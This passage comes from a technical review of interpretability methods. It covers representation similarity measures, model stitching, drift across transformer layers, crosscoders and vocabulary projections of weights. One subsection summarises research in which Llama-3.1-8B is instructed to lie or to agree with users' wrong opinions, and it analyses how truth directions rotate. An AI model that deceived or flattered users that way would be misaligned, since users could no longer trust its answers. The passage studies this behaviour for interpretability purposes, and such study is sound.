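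The fits distinguish the three cases correctly. Allowing a rotation improves the fit by 100 percentage points for the rotated states and not at all for the others. The stretched states need the full linear map. When the feature is replaced, the best linear fit leaves a third of the variation in $Y$ unexplained, all of it due to the new feature. Fitting from $Y$ to $X$ leaves 20% of the variation in $X$ unexplained, all of it due to the French feature, which the later state has lost.

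The part that the linear fit leaves unexplained is an upper bound on new content, because it also includes old information that a layer has transformed nonlinearly. One example is the plural feature, which a ReLU neuron moves to a new direction for plural nouns and leaves in place for singular ones.

The fits also work in the case where the rotations in SliceGPT were misleading, in which a later layer adds an independent signal to the second of two axes. The Procrustes rotation is the identity here, because it matches the states token by token and the old values are still on their original axes. CKA drops to 0.38, although neither old feature has moved.

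In a network with skip connections, a gain from rotation can look like a change of basis even when a feature can still be read along its original direction. Suppose a layer reads a feature with value $a$ from the first axis and writes a copy along the second, so the state changes from $(a, 0)$ to $(a, a)$. The identity explains only half of the new state, while a 45-degree rotation with scaling explains all of it. Yet a neuron that reads along the first axis still gets exactly $a$. A gain from rotation therefore shows that old information now also lies along other directions, but not that it has left the original one.

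Vompa and Tammet (2026), in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, fitted rotations within a single 8-layer transformer with a 256-dimensional stream, which they trained on logic puzzles. Each input token carried a known vector for its role in the puzzle, such as "rule" or "conclusion". The cosine between the states and these vectors fell with depth, and rotating the states back towards the input space recovered much of it. They interpret this as layers rotating the representation. The roles do seem to remain linearly readable, but one would expect the same result if layers had copied the roles to new directions and left the originals in place.

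### Where the measures go wrong

*Outlier dimensions* can dominate CKA because it depends on the squares of variances. Suppose one of a stream's 1,000 dimensions has a standard deviation 20 times that of the others. If a layer kept that coordinate and replaced the other 999 with unrelated values, CKA would still be 0.99. A linear fit would leave 71% of the variation unexplained, and CCA, which gives every direction equal weight, would be 0.001. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) shows algebraically that, in a simplified case, CKA reduces to a fourth-degree function of the sizes of the directions, whereas the Procrustes distance contains only squares. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation removes the problem, but then rotating the coordinates can change the score.

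Kornblith and colleagues nonetheless see CKA's dependence on size as a strength. The largest directions of variation are similar in networks trained from different random starting points, and training proceeds faster along large directions, so a measure that treats all directions alike loses real information. CCA counts tiny, noisy directions as much as large ones. Two variants try to correct this. SVCCA drops the smallest directions before comparing, and projection-weighted CCA gives more weight to directions that account for more of the activations.

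*Too few tokens* make a measure meaningless if invertible linear maps leave it unchanged. Kornblith and colleagues prove that such a measure gives the same result for every full-rank set of states once there are at least as many dimensions as tokens, because a linear map can then carry any such set exactly onto any other. The most flexible fit on the ladder has the same problem. In the largest GPT-2, it has 2.56 million free parameters (1,600 × 1,600) and would fit random noise perfectly on 1,600 tokens. The fit therefore needs many more tokens than dimensions, and a second set of tokens to test it on.

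*Disagreement with function* is harder to fix. Csiszárik and colleagues inserted a linear map into a trained image classifier, started it at the identity, and trained it to lower the CKA between the states before and after the map while keeping the classifier accurate. CKA fell below 0.7, but accuracy barely changed. By comparison, separately trained networks of that type had an average CKA of 0.92 after a fitted map. Conversely, most rotations of a layer's output would leave CKA at 1 but ruin a trained network, because the next layer's weights don't rotate with it.

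*Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* compares similarity measures by checking whether the distance each gives between two sets of states increases with the difference in how well a simple classifier can use them. CKA and CCA often did poorly, while the Procrustes distance did consistently well. Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, repeated the comparison on image classifiers and found Procrustes less reliable. In one test, on a transformer trained to read house numbers, the correlation between Procrustes distance and function was not significant.

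Measures unaffected by rotation also miss any meaning the individual coordinates have. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, used 627 sentences to match each unit of one language model to the most strongly correlated unit of another. On held-out sentences, the matched units had an average correlation of 0.27. Randomly rotating one model's axes before matching lowered the average to 0.25, with a drop in all 12 pairs of models. The drop is small but consistent, so the coordinates of the states are not entirely arbitrary.

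### Stitching two half-networks together

A low Procrustes distance still doesn't show that later layers could use the translated states. Stitching tests this directly. It takes the layers of network $A$ up to layer $l$ and the layers of network $B$ after layer $m$, freezes both, and trains a simple map $s$ between them, the stitching layer. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, define the stitching penalty as the loss added by the replacement:

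$$\min_s\ \mathcal{L}\big(B_{>m} \circ s \circ A_{\le l}\big) - \mathcal{L}(B)$$

They point out that the choice of maps for $s$ determines which differences do not affect the penalty. Allowing only the identity, then rotations, then affine maps gives a functional version of the ladder, which measures lost accuracy instead of unexplained variation.

Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi introduced the method in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (2014). They replaced the early layers of AlexNet, an image classifier, with those of another network trained on the same images. With the identity as the stitching layer, the error rate was over 99%. A trained linear stitch reduced it to between 43% and 50%, depending on the layer, compared with 43% for the original AlexNet. When the early layers came from a network trained to recognise places, the first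 two convolutional layers were still almost interchangeable, but stitching at the fifth gave an error rate of 65%. The two networks trained on the same images had learned largely compatible information in different coordinates, while the deeper layers of the places network also differed in content.

Bansal and colleagues found the same pattern in several architectures, including a vision transformer, when they stitched networks trained from different random starting points. In one experiment they stitched a network trained on labelled images to one trained mostly without labels. Accuracy fell by at most 3 percentage points, while CKA between the same networks ranged from 0.35 to 0.9. They see several advantages in stitching. A drop of 3 percentage points in accuracy has a clear meaning, unlike the difference between a CKA of 0.8 and one of 0.9. Adding a thousand random coordinates to a representation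 lowers CKA, but a stitching layer can discard them. Stitching can also show that one representation works better than another, whereas CKA can only show that the two differ. To check that the stitching layer wasn't learning the task by itself, they stitched in the lower half of an untrained network, and the drop in accuracy was large.

There are two ways to train the stitching layer. Direct matching minimises the distance between the translated states and the states the upper network normally receives, as the ladder of fits does. Task-loss matching minimises the error of the stitched network's final output. Csiszárik and colleagues compared the two on pairs of convolutional image classifiers. Task-loss matching came close to the original accuracy at nearly every layer, while accuracy collapsed at several layers under direct matching. In later layers, a rotation did as well as an unrestricted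 least-squares map. When they limited the map to a few dimensions, task-loss matching again did better, which suggests that the directions with the most variance are not always the ones the upper network needs.

*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) shows that kernel alignment, the quantity behind CKA, bounds the error that remains after the best stitch. This is consistent with the rotation example because the best stitch can undo the rotation.

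### Stitching layers of the same network

Basis drift concerns different layers of one network, and task-loss matching gives unexpected results when the layers are at different depths. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) stitched every ordered pair of 16 small image classifiers at every combination of layers. The output of a late layer worked well as input to almost any earlier point in the other network, even one far away, although they had expected each layer to match only one or two layers at a similar depth. The stitching layer might only need to pass on the class of the image, which the network has already computed by a late layer. Or it might produce states that lead to the right answer but are unlike anything the receiving network normally gets. They tested the second explanation by measuring how far the stitched states were from the normal ones, but the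 results were inconclusive.

Balogh and Jelasity stitched networks to themselves and checked whether each comparison method rated every layer as most similar to itself, using ten copies each of a convolutional network and a small vision transformer. CKA, CCA, Procrustes and direct matching were right every time. Task-loss matching was right for 63.75% of layers in the convolutional networks and 24.17% in the transformers, even though its training began from the correct answer, the identity map. They then trained detectors to tell a layer's normal states from abnormal ones, and in most cases the detectors separated the stitched states from the normal ones almost perfectly. Accuracy had stayed high even though training on the final output had moved the states away from those the upper network normally receives.

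Direct matching largely avoids this because it penalises unfamiliar states. Its scores also correlated best overall with how usable the states were, with rank correlations between 0.67 and 0.89 across all tests. However, every method was poor at matching layers between separately trained transformers. CKA did best, but found the matching layer in another copy only 35% of the time, compared with 96% in the convolutional networks.

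All of these experiments used image classifiers. In a language model, the simplest stitch is the tuned lens, which connects an intermediate layer directly to the final normalisation and unembedding matrix. Only this fixed readout follows the stitch, so the tuned lens can't show whether the middle layers would work with the translated states as input.

### Successful stitches between unrelated representations

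Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, object that a stitch can succeed even when the two halves represent entirely different information. They trained one network to recognise handwritten digits in greyscale and another to recognise patches of plain colour. They stitched the lower part of the colour network to the upper part of the digit network and trained the stitch to turn each colour into an assigned digit. The digit network was 99% accurate on digits, and the stitched network was 100% accurate on colours at every layer.

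They also replaced the lower network with noise, drawing a random vector for each class and scattering artificial states around it. When they stitched this noise into a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, accuracy was under 5% at the first two blocks, 97% at the third and 100% from the fourth on. The same network scores 76% on photographs. In another test, they stitched a network to itself so that it labelled each 0 as a 1, each 1 as a 2, and so on, and this also worked well in later layers.

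Smith and colleagues think that these stitches work because the states form well-separated clusters, one for each class, and accuracy fell as they increased the scatter around each centre. The geometry supports this, because in a space with nine or more dimensions an affine map can generally send ten cluster centres to any ten points, including points that the upper network classifies as required. Clustering also explains why an untrained network was a weak control in the earlier work, since its random states don't cluster by class. This shortcut should be harder in a language model, although none of these experiments tested that. GPT-2 chooses among 50,257 tokens, but its states have at most 1,600 dimensions, so an affine map can't freely place a centre for every token.

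A failed stitch is also ambiguous. Balogh and Jelasity still regard the failure of a stitch trained on task loss as evidence that two layers are not functionally similar, but Smith and colleagues reply that a working map may exist that training did not find.

Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, accept the objection and change the test. For each training image, they start from random noise and adjust it until the lower network gives it almost the same state as the image. A network that relies on different cues will usually respond differently to the two inputs. They train the stitching layer on these artificial inputs, with the upper network's own responses as the target, and evaluate it on real images. The stitching layer can succeed only if both networks are insensitive to roughly the same differences between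 inputs.

In their main experiment, the upper network had learned from ordinary images and the lower one from images with added pixels whose colour gave away the class. Under ordinary stitching, the two scored as highly similar in deep layers with either task-loss or direct matching, so direct matching alone doesn't resolve the objection. With the artificial inputs, agreement quickly dropped to chance. The new test also largely prevented the stitching layer from using coloured pixels that were new to both networks, although in a small vision transformer, versions trained on the final output still used such cues to some extent. Athanasiadis and colleagues concede that there is no independent standard for true similarity, so they can only check that the results are sensible where the answer seems obvious.

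### From a fitted map to a weight reading

Suppose that direct matching finds a map $M$ from the states after layer $l$ to those that layer $m$ reads, and that it passes every test above. The natural repair is to insert it into the virtual weight. With states as columns again, this gives

$$W_{in}^m\, M\, W_{out}^l$$

CKA could not supply this repair because it yields only a score, and the repair needs a map. A stitch trained on task loss does yield a map, but that map is chosen for its effect on the output and may produce states that never occur in the model. Direct matching is the best of the three, but its map can still give the wrong answer because it describes which states occur together, not what causes them.

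Suppose two networks process phrases such as "these dogs" and "this dog". In both, an early neuron writes the noun's number, plural or singular, along $e_1$ in the state at the noun. In the first network, a later MLP reads $e_1$ and also writes the number along $e_2$. In the second, no later component reads $e_1$, and an attention head copies the number of "these" or "this" from the previous position and writes it along $e_2$. Because the determiner and noun agree in number, both networks can produce exactly the same states at the noun. Any measure computed from these states alone then gives the same score for both networks, and any fit to them gives the same map, which sends $e_1$ to $e_1 + e_2$.

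The corrected virtual weight between the early neuron and a later one that reads $e_2$ is therefore the same in both networks. It is right in the first network but wrong in the second, where the early neuron has no effect on $e_2$ and the original virtual weight of zero was correct. To tell the two networks apart, one has to change the state along $e_1$ while the model runs and check whether the state along $e_2$ also changes.

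## How much do representations change from layer to layer in trained models?

Studies of drift across layers in trained language models seem to disagree, in large part because they measure different kinds of change. Neighbouring layers have similar states, and models keep working when researchers swap two neighbouring layers. Yet a concept's direction can turn by more than 70 degrees over the layers that build it.

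### Covariance

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* compares the covariance matrices of every pair of layers in EleutherAI's Pythia 12B, using covariance similarity, a measure that ignores the overall length of the states. Two outlier dimensions appear at layer 4 and dominate the covariance, so the raw comparison mostly shows whether both layers have them. Without those two dimensions, similarity falls smoothly as the layers get further apart. Higher similarity also predicts a smaller increase in loss when a translator trained for one layer is used on another (rank correlation −0.78).

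Similarity would fall in this way even if no feature ever moved. Suppose that each layer writes an independent signal of the same variance into directions that were empty before. The covariance similarity between layers $m$ and $n$, with $m < n$, is then

$$\frac{\langle \Sigma_m, \Sigma_n\rangle}{\lVert\Sigma_m\rVert_F\,\lVert\Sigma_n\rVert_F} = \sqrt{\frac{m}{n}}$$

where $\Sigma_m$ is the covariance matrix at layer $m$. Pythia 12B has 36 layers. In a network of that depth built this way, layers 9 and 36 would have a similarity of 0.5, although everything the first nine layers wrote would still lie along its original directions. The covariance results show that states vary along different directions at different depths, which is a problem for the logit lens, but not that a virtual weight between two of those layers is wrong.

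### Norms

The norm of the state also grows with depth. In the largest GPT-2, it grows by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41, an almost fivefold increase. Many other models have similar phases of exponential growth, although in a few the norm shrinks over some layers. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (Lawson, Farnik and colleagues, 2025) found that the average norm rises with depth in Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

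Later layers probably write longer vectors because each layer reads only the normalised state, which carries little information about how long a vector must be to cancel an old feature. Writing new features at slightly greater length is easier than cancelling old ones, and it makes the old ones relatively small. In GPT-2's attention layers, the output-value matrices grow at about the same rate as the heads' outputs, so the growth is visible in the weights. In the MLPs, part of the growth comes from a larger share of neurons being active in later layers.

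A vector from layer 5 therefore makes up about a fifth as much of the normalised state by layer 41 as it did at first. Virtual weights into a late reader capture this dilution for attention heads, because late heads have larger matrices. They can miss it for MLP neurons, because they don't reflect how often a neuron is active.

### Outlier dimensions and preferred axes

In their 2023 study of preferred axes, Elhage and colleagues counted a coordinate as an outlier if its absolute value ever exceeded 6 on a test batch of about 131,000 tokens. A typical layer of their 200-million-parameter model had 20 to 60 outliers among its 1,280 coordinates, and the number grew with depth. They also measured kurtosis, which is higher when a few values are much larger than the rest. If the coordinates had no special role, a state's values should look like random draws from a normal distribution, which has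 a kurtosis of 3. The trained model's kurtosis was far higher but fell to almost exactly 3 when they randomly rotated the states.

The most extreme outliers, called massive activations, are hundreds or thousands of times larger than a typical value. According to *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), they sit at a single token position and hardly change between inputs. They can therefore dominate a comparison of layers while carrying almost no information about the text. De Varda and colleagues left the first token out of their averages because in most models its state vector was so long that it inflated their results.

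Researchers disagree about whether models need these activations. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* describes a 1.4-billion-parameter model that Park and colleagues (2025) trained on a trillion tokens with an optimiser other than Adam, and that model lacked the usual outliers. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) tested whether outliers arise because one stream is used for too many purposes, by giving models with 160 and 290 million parameters a separate, protected channel for their answer. The outlier at the start token formed again inside the protected channel, and training that channel to be sparse made the outlier larger.

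Both results could hold if models need a large vector at the start token, for instance to influence where attention goes, while the optimiser determines whether that vector lies along a few coordinates. A kurtosis of 3 rules out only this alignment, not a large vector spread evenly over all the coordinates.

Outliers are also some evidence that layers share a basis. When Elhage and colleagues placed one shared rotation between the stream and all the layers, the outliers reappeared in the coordinates that the layers compute in, but they almost disappeared when each layer had its own rotation. A single layer produces only a weak preference for certain coordinates, so the strong preference in ordinary models seems to require many layers to use the same coordinates.

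The weaker preference for models' own axes that de Varda and colleagues measured across models develops mostly during training. They matched units between pairs of Pythia models trained from different random seeds. At the start of training, the models' own axes matched better than random rotations by an average correlation of 0.003, which was not significant. By the end, the advantage grew to 0.014. The best rotation they found matched better than the models' own axes in every comparison, so most information is still spread over many coordinates. Their scores average over layers and compare different models, so they don't test whether a coordinate keeps its role from one layer to the next.

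In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) followed single coordinates through a model and found strong continuity between layers. But skip connections produce much of this continuity by themselves. If a layer adds a vector half as long as the state and perpendicular to it, the new state still has a cosine of 0.89 with the old one, whatever the added vector represents.

### Angles between successive states

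*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti et al., 2026) measures the angle between a token's state after one layer and its state after the next in the 24-layer Pythia-410m. In the middle layers, the angle is about 0.45 radians, or 26 degrees, for 99.6% of tokens. The states of the other 0.4% hardly turn in these layers, and most of the tokens checked from this group were the first in their documents. One would expect this if a massive activation dominates the state of these tokens.

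If each layer turns the state by 26 degrees (0.45 radians) in a direction unrelated to earlier turns, the state's cosine with its starting value shrinks by a factor of $\cos 0.45 = 0.90$ per layer and reaches 0.10 after 22 layers. Liu and colleagues found that the angles between neighbouring updates are typically large, whereas in a steady, gradual rotation each update would point in nearly the same direction as the last. They caution that they had no calibrated reference for how large these angles should be.

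The angles also suggest that layers remove some of what is already in the stream. A layer could turn the state by 26 degrees just by adding a perpendicular vector, but this would lengthen the state by 11%, and Liu and colleagues report that norms change little in the middle layers. Each layer would have to cancel about 10% of the current state if the norm stayed constant, or about 6% if the norm grew by 4.5% per layer, as in GPT-2. Some of the cancelled part may be the constant mean, which carries no information about the token. The angles can't show whether layers re-encode the rest along other directions or discard it.

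In *On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models*, Yoo (2026) tried to separate changes of coordinates from other computation. For each token, Yoo found other tokens with similar states and fitted a simple map (diagonal, orthogonal or low-rank) from their states at one layer to their states at the next. The map then predicted the layer's update to the original token without using any other position in the text. The predicted updates pointed in almost the same direction as the real ones. The part the map missed was often more than 60 degrees from the predicted update.

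Yoo then ran the remaining layers on the predicted state. The model's output tended to change more when the prediction error was larger, with average rank correlations from 0.32 in DistilGPT2 to 0.91 in Pythia-70m. The same pattern appeared in Mamba, which has no attention. Yoo concludes that most of an update reparameterises the state, while the part the simple map misses contains much of the computation that affects the output.

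This probably overstates how much of the update is a change of coordinates, because a change of basis applies the same map to every token and Yoo fits a separate map around each one. A collection of local maps can approximate almost any function of a token's own state, including an MLP that detects a name and writes a related fact into an empty direction. The correlation is also weak evidence, because a larger error should change the output more whichever part of the update it comes from. The experiment does support the claim that a layer's update at a position depends largely on the state at that position.

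### Features across layers

*Geometric Evolution Maps* measures how far the directions of individual concepts turn between the layer where a model starts to assemble a concept and the layer where it finishes. The average cosine is 0.285, an angle of 73 degrees. Estimation error alone would lower the cosine only to about 0.97 at the layer where the concept is clearest, and somewhat further at the starting layer, where the estimates are noisier. The average also depends on how the method divides a network's depth, since concepts that span more layers tend to turn further (the correlation between cosine and number of layers is −0.53).

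Later layers would also produce a cosine of about 0.285 if they kept the original vector and added an orthogonal one 3.4 times as long, so the concept may still be represented along its original direction.

Crosscoders follow features without requiring researchers to choose the concepts in advance. They are sparse autoencoders that cover several layers at once. For each token, a crosscoder computes one list of feature activations $f$ from all the layers together, and then reconstructs each layer with its own set of directions:

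$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_l W_{enc}^l\, x^l + b_{enc}\Big), \qquad \hat{x}^l = W_{dec}^l\, f + b_{dec}^l$$

Column $i$ of $W_{dec}^l$ is the direction of feature $i$ at layer $l$. The crosscoder therefore identifies a feature by the tokens on which it is active, and the feature's direction can change from layer to layer.

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, trained a crosscoder on all the layers of an 18-layer model. It did substantially better than 18 separate autoencoders with the same total number of features, so the layers share a lot of structure. Most features were strongest at one layer and faded gradually on either side. Their directions were much more stable than chance, but most drifted substantially, even across layers where the feature stayed strong. Some features kept nearly the same direction wherever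 they were strong, while others persisted through the whole model while their direction changed rapidly.

A second experiment suggests how this happens. Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder to read the state before an MLP and to reconstruct both that state and the MLP's output. Some features appeared only in the state, some only in the output, and some in both. For features in both, the direction in the state and the direction in the output were positively but fairly weakly correlated, and the correlation varied widely between features. They suggest that MLPs pass on many features without changing them nonlinearly, "but along a different axis".

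Re-encoding would also require the MLP to erase the feature from its old direction, which the experiment doesn't show. The researchers present all of these results as preliminary.

There is also reason to doubt that each crosscoder feature is one feature at every layer. In *fmxcoders*, Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026) trained crosscoders on eight middle layers in each of four models: GPT-2 small, two Pythia models and Gemma 2 2B. They set each layer's states to zero in turn at the crosscoder's input and measured how much each feature's activation changed. The sum of these changes over the layers, divided by the largest one, gives a score between 1, when the feature depends on a single layer, and 8, when it depends equally on all of them. The average was about 2. The same score was above 7 when computed from the lengths of the features' direction vectors, which made the features appear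 to span nearly all the layers.

So a crosscoder may detect a feature at one or two layers and, at the others, learn whatever tends to occur with it. Some of the drift Lindsey and colleagues saw could then come from different features that occur together. But a low score doesn't show that the information exists at only two layers, because the crosscoder can read it from one layer even if all eight carry it.

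Demou and colleagues built each feature's weights at all layers from a small shared set of components, and hid random layers during training so that features couldn't rely on a single layer. These two changes to the method roughly doubled the score and reduced the reconstruction error by 25–50%. Features that depended on several layers tended to detect concepts such as US states, while those tied to one layer mostly detected surface patterns such as digits. The lower error suggests that the layers share structure that standard crosscoders don't use.

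Lawson and colleagues trained a single sparse autoencoder in which each feature has the same direction at every layer. Across 10 million tokens, individual features were active at many different layers, and the spread within a typical feature accounted for 54–88% of the total variance in layer number. On any one token, however, a feature was usually active at only one layer, and its spread across layers was only about 1–10% of its overall spread. If the residual stream simply carried features forward, a feature that switched on at one layer should have stayed on at later ones.

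To test whether a change of basis was responsible, they applied the tuned lens's translators to the states of three Pythia models before training the autoencoder. They expected features to stay active across more layers once the layers shared similar coordinates, but the increase on single tokens was modest. Over many tokens, the within-feature share fell to between 37% and 41%. So a separate affine change of basis at each layer doesn't seem to be the main reason that features switch off.

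Two things weaken that conclusion. The translators are trained to reproduce the model's final predictions, so they may not align features that have little effect on those predictions. The autoencoder also kept only the 32 strongest features for each state, so a feature could be excluded because later layers had added stronger ones, even if it was still in the stream along its original direction.

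### Truth directions when a model lies

Some changes in a representation's direction across layers are part of how the model does its task. Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in Motion*, gave Llama-3.1-8B true and false statements and told it either to answer honestly or to lie. At each layer, they computed one truth direction for honest prompts and another for lying prompts, each the difference between the average states for true and false statements. The two directions were nearly parallel in early layers, but from about layer 9 of 32 they moved apart, becoming perpendicular and then almost opposite.

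They measured rotation as the largest drop in the cosine between the two directions from any layer in the first half of the network to any layer in the second. The maximum possible drop is 2. To test significance, they shuffled the labels 10,000 times and recomputed the drop each time.

| Task | Prompt variants | Average drop in cosine | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying | 148 | 1.45 | < 0.0001 |
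| Describing a scene from someone else's side of a table | 20 | 1.40 | < 0.0001 |
| Agreeing with a user's wrong opinion | 97 | 1.16 | 0.63 |
| Hallucination (control) | 20 | 0.88 | 0.0003 |

Yang and colleagues interpret the first three tasks as showing the same rotation, but agreement with a wrong opinion fails their own test. The control passes it, although they expected no rotation there and its drop is the smallest. The results for lying and the scene task are stronger. The drop was also smaller (1.03) for the few prompts that failed to make the model lie, and the pattern was noisier in Olmo-3-7B, which followed the instruction less reliably.

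The model must be processing honest and lying prompts differently, because a change of coordinates between layers can't explain these results. Both kinds of prompt go through the same layers, and a rotation applied to every state would turn both truth directions equally, leaving the angle between them unchanged.

It need not be moving any feature, though. Suppose that the truth of the statement always lies along $e_1$ and the answer the model is about to give always lies along $e_2$. With an honest prompt, true statements lead to the answer "True", so the difference between true and false statements points along $(1, k)$, where $k$ is the strength of the answer feature relative to the truth feature. With a lying prompt the answers are reversed, and the difference points along $(1, -k)$. The cosine between the two is

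$$\frac{1 - k^2}{1 + k^2}$$

Before the model has computed an answer, $k$ is 0 and the cosine is 1. The cosine falls to 0 when the two features are equally strong, and to −0.8 when the answer feature is three times as strong as the other. A ratio of about 1.6 gives the average drop of 1.45 that Yang and colleagues measured, without either feature changing direction. In this case, a virtual weight that reads truth along $e_1$ would be correct at every depth.

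Yang and colleagues also replaced the outputs of attention heads in honest runs with their averages from lying runs. Replacing a handful of heads, concentrated in layers 13 to 15, changed both the model's answer and the angle between the truth directions, while replacing the same number of random heads had almost no effect. They conclude that the rotation and the lying probably share a cause. Heads that use the instruction to set the answer would change both.

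### Skipped and swapped layers

Experiments that rearrange the network provide the strongest evidence for stability. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones without retraining, and the models kept 72–95% of their original prediction accuracy. In a swap, the later layer receives a state without the earlier layer's output, and the earlier layer receives a state that already contains the later layer's output. If each layer put the whole state into new coordinates, both would get the wrong values.

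The experiments provide less evidence about layers that are far apart. Suppose the direction carrying a feature turns by 26 degrees at each layer. After two neighbouring layers are swapped, a component that reads the feature one layer out of place still receives 90% of its value. Deleting a layer also leaves every later layer only one turn out of step. A model could therefore tolerate both changes even if, after 20 unrelated turns, a feature's direction had only a 12% overlap with its original direction. The swap results limit how much drift there can be per layer, but a virtual weight between distant layers depends on the total drift.

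### Where drift is largest

Representations change most at the two ends of the network. In the Pythia models that Liu and colleagues compared, the first and last layers turn the state by nearly 90 degrees, whatever the model's depth. In the tuned lens paper's covariance comparisons, the final layer often differs sharply from those just before it. Lad and colleagues propose four stages of processing that would help explain this. The earliest layers combine neighbouring tokens into representations that depend on context, and the next ones build features of the task and of the things the text mentions. Around the middle of the network, the states start to align more with the vocabulary. The last layer then removes features that are no longer useful and would add noise to the prediction.

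Drift per layer is smaller in deeper models. Lawson and colleagues found that the average cosine between neighbouring layers, after subtracting each layer's mean, rises with model size across the Pythia models. Liu and colleagues found that the average angle between neighbouring layers in the middle of the model is roughly inversely proportional to depth. In experiments by Lad and colleagues, models with more layers were more robust to having layers deleted or swapped. Whether the total drift is also smaller depends on how the rotations from layer to layer combine. If they are all in the same direction, halving the angle and doubling the number of layers leaves the total unchanged. If their directions are unrelated, the same change would raise the cosine across the middle layers from 0.10 in the 24-layer Pythia-410m to about 0.31 in a 48-layer model.

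Outliers vary more by model family than by size. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports values of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, whereas in the larger Llama-3-8B and OLMo-1124-7B the values grow gradually and reach only 30 to 40 in the final layers. In models with very large values in the middle layers, one or two directions account for 50–90% of the variance in those layers, compared with hundreds of directions in models where values grow gradually. A covariance or CKA score for the middle layers of a model like Qwen2.5-1.5B therefore mostly describes one or two directions.

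## Can weights from early and middle layers be read in terms of words?

According to Lad and colleagues, states start to align with the vocabulary around the middle of a model. If they are right, projecting a neuron's output vector $v$ onto the vocabulary, as $W_U v$, should give meaningful tokens in late layers and make less sense in early ones. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, names the assumption of a shared basis as the main limitation of this projection. Researchers have nevertheless projected weights from every depth and found that some early ones are readable.

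### Output vectors that promote words

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) compares an MLP to a memory. Each neuron's input vector is a key that detects a pattern in the text, and its output vector is a value that represents the tokens likely to follow that pattern. The evidence that output vectors represent likely next tokens came mainly from upper layers.

Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, applied the reading to all layers. Suppose a neuron with activation $m$ adds $mv$ to the state $x$, and let $u_w$ be the row of $W_U$ for token $w$. Leaving out normalisation, the logit lens then gives

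$$p(w \mid x + mv) \propto e^{u_w \cdot x}\; e^{m\,(u_w \cdot v)}$$

The score $u_w \cdot v$ doesn't depend on the input, so an analyst can rank the whole vocabulary by it from the weights alone. In the last layer, the ranking shows how the neuron changes the model's prediction. In earlier layers, it shows only how the neuron changes the logit lens's prediction, and later layers can still process the neuron's output.

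To test the reading, they sampled ten output vectors from each layer of the 12-layer GPT-2 and of WikiLM, a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. Graduate students looked at the 30 highest-scoring tokens for each vector and noted any pattern shared by at least four of those tokens, such as drinks or adverbs. The score was the share of top tokens that fit a pattern. The baseline was a set of random vectors with the same mean and spread as the real ones.

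| Vectors projected | GPT-2 | WikiLM |
|---|---|---|
| Output vectors of single neurons | 36.7% | 55.1% |
| Random vectors | 16% | 22.7% |
| Outputs of whole MLPs | 11.8% | 19.7% |

The first and last rows leave out patterns of very common words and punctuation. Whole MLP outputs did no better than random vectors, so the reading works only for one neuron at a time.

Across layers, the score for single neurons ranged from 20% to 65% in GPT-2 and from 40% to 70% in WikiLM. Geva and colleagues conclude that neurons at every depth promote recognisable concepts. This overstates the result for GPT-2's lowest-scoring layers, since 20% is close to what random vectors score. But the annotators saw the tokens without context, so they probably missed some patterns.

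Geva and colleagues found causal evidence by intervening on GPT-2. They picked ten neurons whose top tokens included words such as "safe" and "thank", and held their activations at a high value. On prompts that tend to produce toxic text, the share of toxic completions fell from 58.5% to 30.8%, though the model also became slightly worse at predicting text. The projections had therefore identified neurons with the expected effect on the output. Because the search covered all layers together, the result provides little evidence about early neurons in particular.

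Later work supports treating neurons as units of analysis. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports features nearly as interpretable as a sparse autoencoder's, without needing a second network to find them.

### Projecting every weight matrix

To project input vectors and attention weights as well, Dar and colleagues needed another step. An input vector $w$ acts through its dot product with the state, so reading it in words means rewriting that product in terms of token scores. Let $W_U^+$ be the pseudo-inverse of the unembedding matrix, which undoes it, so that $W_U^+ W_U = I$. Then

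$$w \cdot x = w^T W_U^+ W_U\, x = \big((W_U^+)^T w\big) \cdot \big(W_U\, x\big)$$

The second factor holds the state's token scores, so the first is the exact reading of $w$ in the same coordinates. The attention matrices work similarly. In practice, Dar and colleagues replaced the pseudo-inverse with the transpose:

| Weights | Exact reading | Reading used |
|---|---|---|
| MLP output vector $v$ | $W_U v$ | $W_U v$ |
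| MLP input vector $w$ | $(W_U^+)^T w$ | $W_U w$ |
| Query-key matrix | $(W_U^+)^T W_{QK} W_U^+$ | $W_U W_{QK} W_U^T$ |
| Output-value matrix | $W_U W_{OV} W_U^+$ | $W_U W_{OV} W_U^T$ |

They did so because people read only the top of a list of 50,257 tokens, and under the pseudo-inverse the top tokens represent the whole vector poorly. This may be because the pseudo-inverse, $W_U^+ = (W_U^T W_U)^{-1} W_U^T$, gives the most weight to directions in which the token vectors are smallest.

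They also justify the transpose by noting that $W_E^T w$ gives the neuron's response to each token's embedding. In GPT-2 this is the same reading, because the embedding and unembedding matrices are shared. In models where they are separate, the analyst has to choose between them. $W_E$ suits early neurons, which read states that are still close to the embeddings, and $W_U$ suits the last layers. Neither is an obvious choice for a neuron in the middle layers.

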